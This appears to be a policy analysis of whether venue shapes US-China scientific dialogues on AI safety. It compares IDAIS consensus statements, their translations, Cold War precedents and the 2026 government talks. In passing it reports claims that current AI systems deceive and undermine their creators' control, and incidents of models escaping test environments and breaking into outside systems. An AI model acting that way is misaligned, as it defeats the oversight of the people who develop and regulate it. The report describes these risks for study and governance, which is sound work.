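Crisis coordination is harder to discuss at a meeting in China than AI safety in general, because planning for an AI emergency means asking who would warn whom, how quickly, and whether governments would tell the truth. Yet in July 2025 six organisations held a workshop on "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI" on the sidelines of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI, one of the hosts. The others were two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations on four continents and met under the Chatham House Rule.

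The workshop can be roughly compared with the Venice round because both dealt with emergencies and involved much the same institutions. Four of the workshop's six hosts had a leader who had signed the Venice statement: Cuéllar at Carnegie, Robert Trager at the Oxford Martin initiative, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan at the two Tsinghua centres. Crisis planning stayed on the agenda when the talks moved to China, so the third premise is wrong about this subject, at least as far as the agenda goes.

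The comparison can't cover what was said in the meetings, because Concordia AI named the workshop's subject and hosts but none of the proposals, whereas the scientists in Venice published theirs. A workshop doesn't need to produce a joint text, so the format may explain why no proposals were published. Participants may have talked frankly about how China would handle an accident, or spent the day on general principles.

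The Tsinghua rules cover any meeting in mainland China that a Tsinghua unit co-hosts with participants from two or more countries, which includes this workshop. If the university considered the subject sensitive, the organisers' pledge would have obliged them to report delegates who strayed into sensitive content. An organiser also bound by the Chatham House Rule would have to break either the rule or the pledge if a delegate did so. Nothing suggests that this happened or that the university treated the workshop as sensitive. But a Chinese participant who knew the rules might have trusted the promise of confidentiality less than a visitor did.

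### Speaking in Venice, answerable in Beijing

Chinese law still applies to Chinese participants when they travel, and most of the other limits on speech also apply in more than one place.

| Limit | Whom it affects | At a meeting in China | At a meeting in Britain or Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference approval | Hosts, and everyone through the agenda | Applies | Does not apply |
| NGO filing | SAIF and its Chinese partner | Applies unless exempt | Does not apply |
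| Chinese secrecy and espionage law | Chinese participants | Applies | Applies |
| Chinese secrecy and espionage law | Foreign participants | Applies | Little practical effect |
| American export controls | Americans and holders of controlled technology | Apply | Apply |
| Employers' confidentiality rules | Company and laboratory staff | Apply | Apply |

A Chinese professor who revealed a state secret in Venice could face prosecution at home. Travellers may also have to report to their employers. At Shanghai International Studies University, staff who go abroad on official business must hand in their official passports within seven days of returning and upload a report on the trip within two weeks, according to *上海外国语大学教职员工因公出国（境）OA申请指南*. The university has no known connection with IDAIS, and its guide does not specify how detailed the report must be, but any duty to report back may make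 people more careful abroad.

Colleagues can also make people more guarded. Each mainland signatory who travelled to Venice would have known that the others could repeat their remarks at home. A Chinese scientist alone among foreigners might speak more freely than one with Chinese colleagues, whether in China or Italy.

Public remarks offer a weak check on whether Chinese experts speak more frankly abroad. Concordia AI reported that at events in Paris in February 2025, Yao described the growth of China's AI safety teams and Fu Ying spoke of "future AI risks". Neither went further than Zhang had in Shanghai the previous summer, when he spoke of existential risk. Chinese experts may have been cautious or candid in both cities, but the venue seems to have made little difference to what they were willing to say in public.

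The location probably matters more for foreign participants than for Chinese ones. In Shanghai, foreigners are under Chinese jurisdiction, while in Venice their main worry is being refused a visa later. They can criticise the Chinese government's record on transparency with much less risk in Venice, and a Chinese colleague can listen without having to answer.

Any remaining advantage of meeting in Europe for Chinese participants would be in private conversation. In Venice, no local organiser had a duty to monitor what they said, as a Chinese university would, and two people could talk on a walk between sessions. A laboratory accident would most likely come up in a conversation like that, and neither the agenda nor the published statement would record it.

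## What the five statements say and leave out

Outsiders can judge the openness of these dialogues most easily from the published statements. If meeting in China limits what scientists can publish, the statements from Ditchley Park, Venice and London should cover subjects missing from those signed in Beijing and Shanghai.

The table compares the statements on twelve subjects. "Stated" means that the signatories named the subject, "hinted" means that their wording covers it without naming it, and "absent" means that their wording doesn't cover it. The Oxford (Ditchley Park) and London entries draw on the English and Chinese texts, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Tsinghua AIR published in full. The Beijing and Venice entries draw on the English texts of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global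 Public Good* (2024). The Shanghai entries draw on two summaries, one by IDAIS and one by Concordia AI. Because summaries can omit things, "unreported" means only that neither one includes the subject.

| Subject | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated, in the closing lines |
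| Existential risk | Stated | Stated | Hinted | Unreported | Absent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Stated | Stated | Hinted | Unreported | Stated |
| Cyberattacks | Absent | Stated | Hinted | Unreported | Stated |
| Racing between states or companies | Stated | Absent | Hinted | Unreported | Absent |
| International body | Hinted | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| International verification or penalties | Absent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Hinted |
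| Limits on open models | Stated | Hinted | Absent | Unreported | Stated |
| The US and China by name | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unreported | Stated |
| Military AI and nuclear command | Absent | Hinted | Absent | Unreported | Absent |
| State surveillance or repression | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unreported | Absent |
| Export controls on chips | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unreported | Absent |

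Racing is the only subject that comes close to the expected pattern. The scientists raised it at Ditchley Park and touched on it in Venice, but left it out in Beijing and London. The claim about Chinese hosting would not predict their leaving it out in London. On extreme risks and enforcement, the Beijing signatories went at least as far as those at any European round.

### Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks

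The Ditchley Park signatories began with misuse. They wrote that people could easily get round the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that later systems would escape human control, and concluded that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades.

In Beijing the scientists repeated the warning and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

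- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which rules out building new systems of similar or greater ability;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
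- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The other four depend on the ban on deception, because a test for power-seeking can't be trusted if the system can fool the tester. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" can be interpreted in many ways. The signatories wanted researchers to turn the lines into workable tests before any system came close to crossing them, and put the burden of proof on developers.

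Deception became the main subject in Shanghai sixteen months later. The signatories wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' control, and tended to do so. As Concordia AI points out, earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. So the strongest claim about loss of control in current systems comes from a meeting in China. It may have been easier to make there if most of the case studies involved American models, but the organisers did not name the models in their summary.

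The London signatories reversed the emphasis, writing almost entirely about people using AI to attack others and mentioning loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. They expected outsiders with very little capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly.

The term "existential risk" appears in the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements but not in the later ones. The Venice statement refers to catastrophe for all of humanity, and the London statement to mass casualties and harm on the scale of a whole society. Meeting in China can't explain the change, since the scientists used the term in Beijing and left it out in Venice and London. Western governments can object to the term too. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in *The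 Times* that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk in the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. Governments negotiated that statement, and nothing suggests that Washington ever put similar pressure on IDAIS.

### Enforcement and market access

The Ditchley Park signatories asked mostly for national rules. Developers would register powerful models, accept independent audits and share risk assessments with the authorities, while governments monitored large data centres. If a system crossed a red line, every copy would have to shut down at once. The only international measure they asked for was a "coordination process", and they didn't describe how it would work.

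In Beijing they asked for much more. Countries would register large training runs as well as models, and would adopt common standards. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The Venice signatories later linked market access to compliance too, but only as one example of a penalty that states could use, whereas the Beijing text said access "should" depend on meeting the standards.

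The Beijing proposal would have required Chinese regulators, too, to let outsiders judge their rules, which fits awkwardly with official policy. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published five months earlier, states that AI providers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey their laws. A joint statement from Beijing could evidently include an idea that the government was unlikely to adopt.

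The Venice signatories gave the fullest account of how enforcement might work. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above the threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and make sure states registered models and set up other basic safeguards. Eventually, states might check each other's claims about safety and large training runs, using independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

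The Shanghai signatories kept the proposal for an international body, which would coordinate standards and verification for red lines that everyone could check. They also asked developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and called for research on systems that are safe by design rather than through safeguards added later.

The London statement proposes no such body, and less international oversight than the Beijing or Shanghai statements. The signatories wanted each leading AI jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delay release, and would put them into a legal compact, since voluntary promises were not enough. Most of the proposed cooperation between countries was practical, such as sharing information on threats, screening orders for synthetic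 DNA and working with Interpol. The scientists expected serious damage within a year, which may be why they did not ask for an institution that would take longer to build.

### Competition, open models and the two governments

At Ditchley Park the scientists said governments should "rein in reckless competition". The Venice signatories addressed competition less directly, asking states to keep cooperation on AI safety separate from geostrategic competition over AI capabilities. This would protect safety research from the race without slowing the race.

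The Beijing signatories may have left competition out because they included Chinese company leaders, who had not signed at Ditchley Park. Executives might accept a ban on self-replicating AI, which they presumably had no plans to build, more readily than a sentence calling competition among their own companies reckless. If so, the venue affected the text indirectly, because meeting in Beijing brought in people who then narrowed it. But the rounds differed in other ways, and the London signatories also left competition out.

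The Ditchley Park signatories were also the only ones to warn that AI systems could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions" even if they did what their designers wanted. This is probably the most politically delicate sentence in the series, since those institutions could include governments and ruling parties. Later signatories did not repeat it in Venice or London either, so the reason could be the larger Chinese presence or a shift in interest towards red lines and testing.

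Open models are a harder test because limits on them would hurt Chinese companies more. Chinese developers are trying to catch up with American companies through cheaper, open-source models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Yet the two Tsinghua founders signed the London statement, which calls for delaying the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities, especially open-weight ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. The statement also recommends filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data of open models.

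In Beijing the scientists wrote only that governments needed "levers to stem distribution" of dangerous models, which could apply to open ones. In Venice they did not mention open models. The subject can be raised at official Chinese events. The World AI Conference in July 2025 issued an action plan that included technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, according to Concordia AI. The plan did not propose holding models back, so it was less demanding than the London statement.

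The London signatories were also the first to name the United States and China. Earlier signatories had referred to "leading AI nations" or simply to states. Ditchley Park and Venice are also in Europe, so a European venue was not enough to produce the change. The London call for the two countries to coordinate treats them as partners with a shared problem, which neither government had much reason to resent.

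### Military AI, surveillance and chips

None of the four statements available in full mentions military AI, nuclear command, state surveillance or export controls on chips. Three of those statements came from meetings in Europe, so moving the meeting out of China does not seem to be enough to get these subjects into the text. The Shanghai statement, which is not available in full, could mention one of them, and that would further weaken the case against Chinese hosting.

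The Beijing red line on weapons comes closest to addressing military AI. It covers "actors" of any kind, and the weapons conventions it mentions bind states. A government that used an AI system to design a better nuclear warhead would cross it. By contrast, the London statement covers only the threat from non-state actors.

Chinese officials discuss military AI in public, so a Chinese host is unlikely to have banned the subject. In the July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council that MIRI quotes, the Chinese ambassador said the world must make sure "autonomous machine killing does not occur". The Foreign Ministry's governance initiative urged all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. The statements more likely leave the subject out because the Brookings talks with CISS already cover it and because computer scientists have no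 special authority on who should control nuclear weapons.

State surveillance is different, because Chinese participants can be held accountable at home for what they sign abroad. Its absence from the European statements therefore counts against a venue effect, but does not rule out the influence of Chinese politics, since a consensus text can include only what the Chinese participants are able to sign.

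Other groups have raised the subject. In March 2026, three weeks before the London round, The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published a declaration by AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government. They wrote that AI was contributing to mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties, and that armed forces had put commercial AI into weapons too early. They had more freedom because they were not trying to find wording for a Chinese-Western dialogue on extreme risks.

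Chinese scientists can sign some language about rights. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun signed in 2025, lists "systematic human rights violations" among the risks that AI could escalate. The phrase accuses no government, so readers in Beijing and Washington can each take it to refer to the other's. This suggests that IDAIS participants could have included a general sentence on rights, and may have left it out because the series is about catastrophe.

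The omission of export controls is the clearest case against blaming the host for what the statements leave out. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Xi criticised the overuse of national security arguments in AI in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A Chinese host would surely have welcomed foreign scientists criticising these controls. Such criticism was more likely to embarrass American participants, some of whom may support the controls as a way to slow a dangerous race. In Beijing the scientists did agree on preventing the proliferation of "the most dangerous technologies" while giving broad access to AI's benefits, which each side could interpret in its own way. The Venice statement mentions chips only as a means of verification.

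Experts can discuss chips in Beijing, as American and Chinese former officials and experts did in October 2025 at an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. Their joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), records that they discussed semiconductors and the two governments' actions over the previous year, which would have been difficult without mentioning export controls. The meeting was the eighth in a series on economic policy, so its participants expected trade disputes to come up. This shows that the purpose of a dialogue can matter more than its location.

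### Events between the rounds

Recent events explain much of what the scientists added from one statement to the next. The Venice signatories could build on AI safety institutes because governments had set them up since the Ditchley Park meeting. In Beijing, the scientists sought to forbid deception by AI systems in advance, and by the Shanghai meeting researchers had collected examples of it.

The London theme also had a history in the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which came out in February 2026 with backing from more than 30 countries. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists among its findings that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse and that AI agents had reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions.

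According to CISS, misuse of AI by non-state actors was also an important topic in its talks with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, in Munich that February. CISS published a collection of six essays on the subject in March. A speaker at a Brookings event said that China and the United States were clearly both worried about such actors obtaining biological and other capabilities. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that in May, after the London round, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists.

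So the London signatories chose a danger that both governments were ready to discuss, but this left out a large part of the problem. In an interview about the report with Transformer, Bengio cited the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The London statement, which he signed a few months later, describes the risk from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. It presents states as the traditional holders of such capabilities and as responsible for preventing misuse. Since the meeting was in London, the omission is better evidence that participants observe this limit everywhere than that a Chinese host pressured them.

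Later events can quickly date a statement. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Their letter followed incidents in which models had got out of poorly isolated test environments and broken into outside systems. The London signatories had written mainly about hostile outsiders, but these breaches came from developers' own models. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and blames the incidents on bad engineering. If the London meeting had taken place in October, its statement would probably have given loss of control more than a few words at the end.

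Timing is a weaker explanation for the omissions. Competition between American and Chinese developers grew between 2023 and 2026, yet the scientists stopped calling for limits on it. Chip controls, also omitted, were in the news throughout the series. The signatories seem to have left out subjects on which they could not agree, or did not expect to.

### English and Chinese versions

The Chinese texts for Ditchley Park and London, the only two available in full, differ from the English, but they are milder in some places and stronger in others. They therefore lack the consistent softening that can show political pressure.

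The English text of the Ditchley Park statement says that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese text says that it will. The English version requires developers to satisfy regulators, and the Chinese requires them to obtain regulators' approval. However, where the English says AI could disempower "existing institutions", the Chinese says it could weaken existing "social mechanisms", which is vaguer and less likely to suggest a government or a party. Someone may have chosen the phrase for that reason, or just disliked the more literal translation.

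The translators do not seem to have worked to a strict standard. In the opening sentence of the Ditchley Park statement, the Chinese version in the original press release calls the risks intolerable, while the one on the IDAIS website calls them unacceptable, as the English does. Censorship seems an unlikely explanation, since a censor would probably not let the stronger word through.

The London statement contains a translation error. The English refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", but what Tsinghua AIR presents as the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Large numbers are easy to mistranslate because Chinese groups digits by ten thousands and English by thousands. The change served no obvious purpose, since it made the amount of money smaller and the number of lives larger.

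A more important difference between the English and Chinese versions of the same statement is how they define a non-state actor. The English term covers individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese term means any group or individual without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign targets under a government contract could fit the English definition, since it is not part of the state, but the Chinese definition excludes it. The group in Bengio's example could be a non-state actor only under the English definition, and only if it was formally private.

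This would suit any government that uses contractors for hacking, including the American one. It could also be an attempt to clarify the definition, since the English version leaves the status of contractors open. Either way, scientists signed the text in London, and signing it there did not keep the two versions aligned.

Summaries of the statements also change their emphasis. After the Venice round, Tsinghua AIR reported in Chinese that countries should make AI safety a core area of academic and technical cooperation. Both its article and the organisers' English summary left out the request to separate this cooperation from geostrategic competition. The Chinese article kept the warning about misuse and loss of control, and the remark that countries could cooperate despite geopolitical tensions.

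### Silence in a consensus text

A joint statement records what all its signatories could accept, which may be much less than they discussed. If 30 people must approve a sentence and each independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting it, the chance that all 30 accept is about 21 percent. Even if each had a 99 percent chance, the sentence would fail about one time in four. Real drafting is more flexible, because people persuade each other and those who disagree can leave without signing. But one or two objections can still remove a sentence, and the published text will not show who objected or whether they were Chinese.

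The same limit applies to evidence of agreement. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, said he found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and the red lines. He was referring to subjects that had made it into the text and to people who had accepted an invitation to discuss them. His remark shows that the red lines were not forced on reluctant participants, but not what the participants disagreed about.

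Organisers have their own reasons for leaving things out. Guest and colleagues advise them to consider publishing a readout, depending on participants' views. In their view, a readout is valuable mainly because it could show American and Chinese experts that the other side shares their concerns. A list of disagreements would serve that purpose badly, so organisers are likely to publish the common ground even after an argumentative meeting.

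Still, some omissions probably do reflect what was discussed. IDAIS lists early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance as topics of the Venice sessions, and all four appear in the statement. The list may be incomplete, but the match suggests that most of the text came from sessions planned in advance. Surveillance and chip controls may then be missing because nobody scheduled a session on them, in which case the subjects were largely chosen before anyone arrived in Venice.

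## Taking turns as host

If organisers settle most of the subjects before anyone arrives, they can also choose which subjects to discuss in which country. IDAIS has met in Britain, China, Italy, China and Britain again, alternating between Europe and China. SAIF does not seem to have announced a rule, but the pattern is probably deliberate. Tossing a coin between Europe and China for each of the four rounds after Ditchley Park would have produced strict alternation only one time in 16.

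When the sides in a dialogue take turns as host, neither always has to travel, and each regularly gets a chance to meet the other's officials. A more ambitious argument for alternating is that the sides can divide the work between venues, doing at each meeting the part that suits its location.

IDAIS alternates in this sense between China and the West, but not between China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, because the United States has never hosted.

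The American and Chinese armed forces strictly take turns hosting the talks they hold under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. In 2026 their working group met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Alternating hosts has not protected the talks from politics. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

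### From Beijing to Venice

The two rounds in 2024 are the best case for a division of labour. Scientists in Beijing agreed on red lines in March, and participants in Venice worked on ways to enforce them in September, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The second text depends on the first, because the Venice signatories asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing but did not list those lines again. When Gardels reprinted the recommendations, he had to add a summary of the red lines in brackets.

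It is less clear that each city suited its task. The Venice meeting included former heads of state and other policy experts who knew how governments negotiate agreements. But the four Chinese company leaders who had signed in Beijing did not sign in Venice, where the subject was what developers should have to prove before releasing a model. The Beijing meeting also included serving officials from a government that could impose such a requirement. An organiser who cared mainly about access to company leaders and officials might have drafted the red lines in Italy and discussed enforcement in China.

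The order SAIF chose has a different advantage. Cai Cuihong warned that China would not accept rules the United States had defined alone. If the scientists had drawn up the red lines in Europe and then presented them in Beijing, Chinese officials could more easily have treated them as foreign demands. Drafting them in Beijing gave Chinese scientists and executives a visible part in the principles before anyone discussed penalties.

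Zhang Ya-Qin believed this had worked. In FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice round, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the series' statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. He gave no examples, and as a founder he had reason to think well of the results.

The work was also not divided cleanly between the two meetings. The Beijing statement already contained means of enforcement, and the Venice signatories were still seeking agreement on the red lines. The sequence may only reflect that people have to define a limit before they can enforce it, wherever they meet.

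The later rounds don't continue this division of labour. After the Shanghai round on deception, a London round on enforcing limits on deceptive systems would have been a second example, but the participants discussed misuse instead. That leaves one example in five meetings. Organisers are also limited in how far they can specialise each venue, because some of the same people need to attend from one meeting to the next, and a completely different group would have to start again.

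### The United States as a missing host

Alternating between China and Europe gives American participants access to Chinese officials without giving Chinese participants the same access in Washington. The organisers have reported no meetings with American officials like those the scientists have held with Chinese officials. American participants can make the case in Washington on their own, but a senator might learn more about Chinese attitudes to AI risk from Yao than from an American participant who had met him.

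An American round might also attract people whom the series has struggled to reach. If company leaders came to the Beijing round because it was convenient, their American counterparts might come to one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A meeting there would also test whether distance or the content of the statements has kept OpenAI's staff from signing.

The organisers do not seem to have explained why they have avoided the United States, but several reasons are likely. Chinese participants would need American visas. After the reported Chinese warnings of early 2025 against travel to the United States, some might also fear questioning at the border or criticism at home. An American host would find it awkward to include staff from an organisation on the US Entity List.

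The reception in Washington might also be cool. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI). Scientists who had called for an international body to oversee AI might find it easier to meet officials in Beijing than in Washington. That would be a reason not to expect too much from an American round, but it wouldn't show that Chinese participants would speak less freely there.

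### Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conferences

Scientists and other private citizens faced the same choices about where to meet during the Cold War. A Pugwash conference met in Moscow in late November 1960, a few weeks after John F. Kennedy won the American presidential election. Two of the American participants, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, were about to join his White House. While in Moscow, they met Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister.

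Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked for Kennedy, later described the conversation. Kuznetsov worried that the new administration would build many more missiles. Rostow argued that a more secure American force would make both countries safer, but Kuznetsov dismissed the idea. The visitors also pressed for the release of two American airmen whose aircraft the Soviet Union had shot down that July. The Soviet government freed them days after Kennedy took office.

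The Moscow location and the election both helped make this meeting possible. Kuznetsov had good reason to meet men who would soon advise an American president, and he might have done so without a conference. Access also did not always require a trip to the other side's capital. That October, the physicist Leo Szilard had spoken with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for about two hours in New York, where Khrushchev was attending the UN General Assembly.

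The Dartmouth Conferences are a closer model for alternation, because two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, took turns as host. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, started them with President Eisenhower's encouragement. Most participants were prominent private citizens, such as writers, scientists and business leaders. They met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, in Crimea in 1961, in Andover, Massachusetts, in 1962 and in Leningrad in 1964.

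After the Leningrad meeting, the banker David Rockefeller went to Moscow and talked with Khrushchev at length, mainly about trade. Arranging this from New York would have been much harder. But Khrushchev lost power less than three months later, so the contact was useful only briefly. Organisers of the AI dialogues face the same problem when officials change jobs before the next round.

Soviet guests were at the meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, when the Cuban missile crisis broke out, and the participants decided to carry on. Cousins became an intermediary between Kennedy, the Pope and Khrushchev, whom he visited in Moscow that December. The relationships that helped him came partly from the Andover dialogue, so a meeting held at home can lead to access to a foreign leader.

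American accounts of these meetings focus on whom the visitors saw and are less helpful on whether Soviet participants spoke more freely in Moscow or Massachusetts. It is clearer that Soviet scientists were reluctant to discuss the details of Soviet weapons wherever they met. The official arms talks that began in Helsinki in 1969 had a similar problem. General Nikolai Ogarkov, a Soviet delegate, asked an American counterpart not to discuss Soviet military matters in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. Helsinki was in a neutral country, but Ogarkov objected to the presence of his own colleagues.

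An important exchange on missile defence also took place in a third country. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that systems for shooting down missiles could speed up the arms race. Many Soviet participants disagreed because defensive weapons seemed harmless to them. Eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the agreements for which Gardels gives Pugwash some credit. It is difficult to credit any one venue, because the argument began in India but American and Soviet scientists continued it in both their countries.

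Pugwash also shows that a country's scientists can rejoin a dialogue before their country hosts it. Chinese scientists took part in the early conferences, stopped in the 1960s and returned in the 1980s, but the annual conference was not held in Beijing until September 1991. The Chinese government had said a month earlier that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the conference cannot have caused that decision.

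### Nuclear talks in Beijing and Shanghai

The unofficial American-Chinese talks on nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a Chinese venue, though some of their achievements had little to do with location. For example, a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese scientists spent years agreeing on a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms, which they published in 2008. In AI Safety in China's collection of expert views, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests similar talks on AI terminology and risk frameworks, along with parallel exercises on AI-related risks.

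Other work required visiting the other country. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, and in 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for securing and tracking nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The exchanges ended the next year, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing information on American warheads and the laboratories' access to the Chinese institute became a liability in Washington.

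From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, helped run regular Track 1.5 talks in Beijing on American and Chinese nuclear forces. American participants could hear from Chinese officers and officials there who would rarely have spoken to them abroad. But even after about 15 years, the Chinese side was reluctant to discuss the size of its arsenal or its plans for expanding it, the subject the American side cared about most. The American government eventually stopped funding the talks, in part because Beijing would not move on to official negotiations.

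The talks resumed in March 2024 at a hotel in Shanghai, the same month as the first IDAIS round in China. Reuters reported in June that the participants had discussed a possible war over Taiwan. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, who led the American side, said the Chinese participants were convinced that China could win such a war without nuclear weapons. Taiwan is the usual example of a sensitive issue in Chinese conference rules, so this is strong evidence that meeting in China does not by itself prevent discussion of a subject. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese participants spoke candidly, because the view they expressed was consistent with Beijing's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

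These precedents are only partly useful for AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so visitors could meet the people in charge by going to the right ministry. Private companies build most advanced AI systems, so meeting their executives may matter as much as meeting officials. That makes a host city's companies more important than they were in Leningrad.

Travel was also harder during the Cold War. A Soviet physicist might have had few other chances to meet American colleagues, whereas Chinese and Western AI researchers read each other's papers within days and meet at large conferences every year, so the first meeting in a rival's country probably mattered more in 1960 than it does now.

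Checking compliance could make visits more important again. The Soviet Union long resisted foreign inspectors, but satellites could count its missile silos. Satellites can't show whether a company has trained a dangerous model, so some verification methods would require access to a developer's staff, records or computers. Scientists who want to test such methods together will eventually need to work in both China and the United States.

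### The two governments' AI talks in 2026

The governments have alternated more strictly than the scientists. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and are due to meet in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Shenzhen and Miami meetings were tied to other summits, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that China hosted and the G20 summit that the United States is hosting.

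The two presidents agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally confirmed it. Trump said in an interview that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

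The first session took place in New York on 20 September, five days before the White House published the results of the Washington summit. It was part of a round of trade negotiations between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

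Which officials lead the dialogue may matter more than which city hosts it. At the 2024 Geneva talks, Chinese Foreign Ministry diplomats met officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Economic officials lead the 2026 dialogue, and they meet wherever the trade talks are held. AI safety could gain from their frequent contact, but it could also suffer if a dispute over tariffs or chips stops the trade talks. Scientists who want to influence the dialogue may need to get to know different officials from those they met in Beijing in 2024.

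The White House fact sheet after the Washington summit promised another session by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It did not explain which incidents would count, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, Chinese negotiators said the September talks had been short of time and that both sides would take up specific problems in November. The account listed questions for that session, such as how to define a major risk, which failures each country should report and how quickly.

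On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical-level talks had taken place but that the two sides had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The same day, Bessent described plans to discuss testing models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

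Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the two governments' understanding of November 2024, announced by the White House after a summit in Lima, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the new agreement.

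The two sides' accounts also differ in emphasis. The Chinese readout contains a general pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which draws on a Reuters article.

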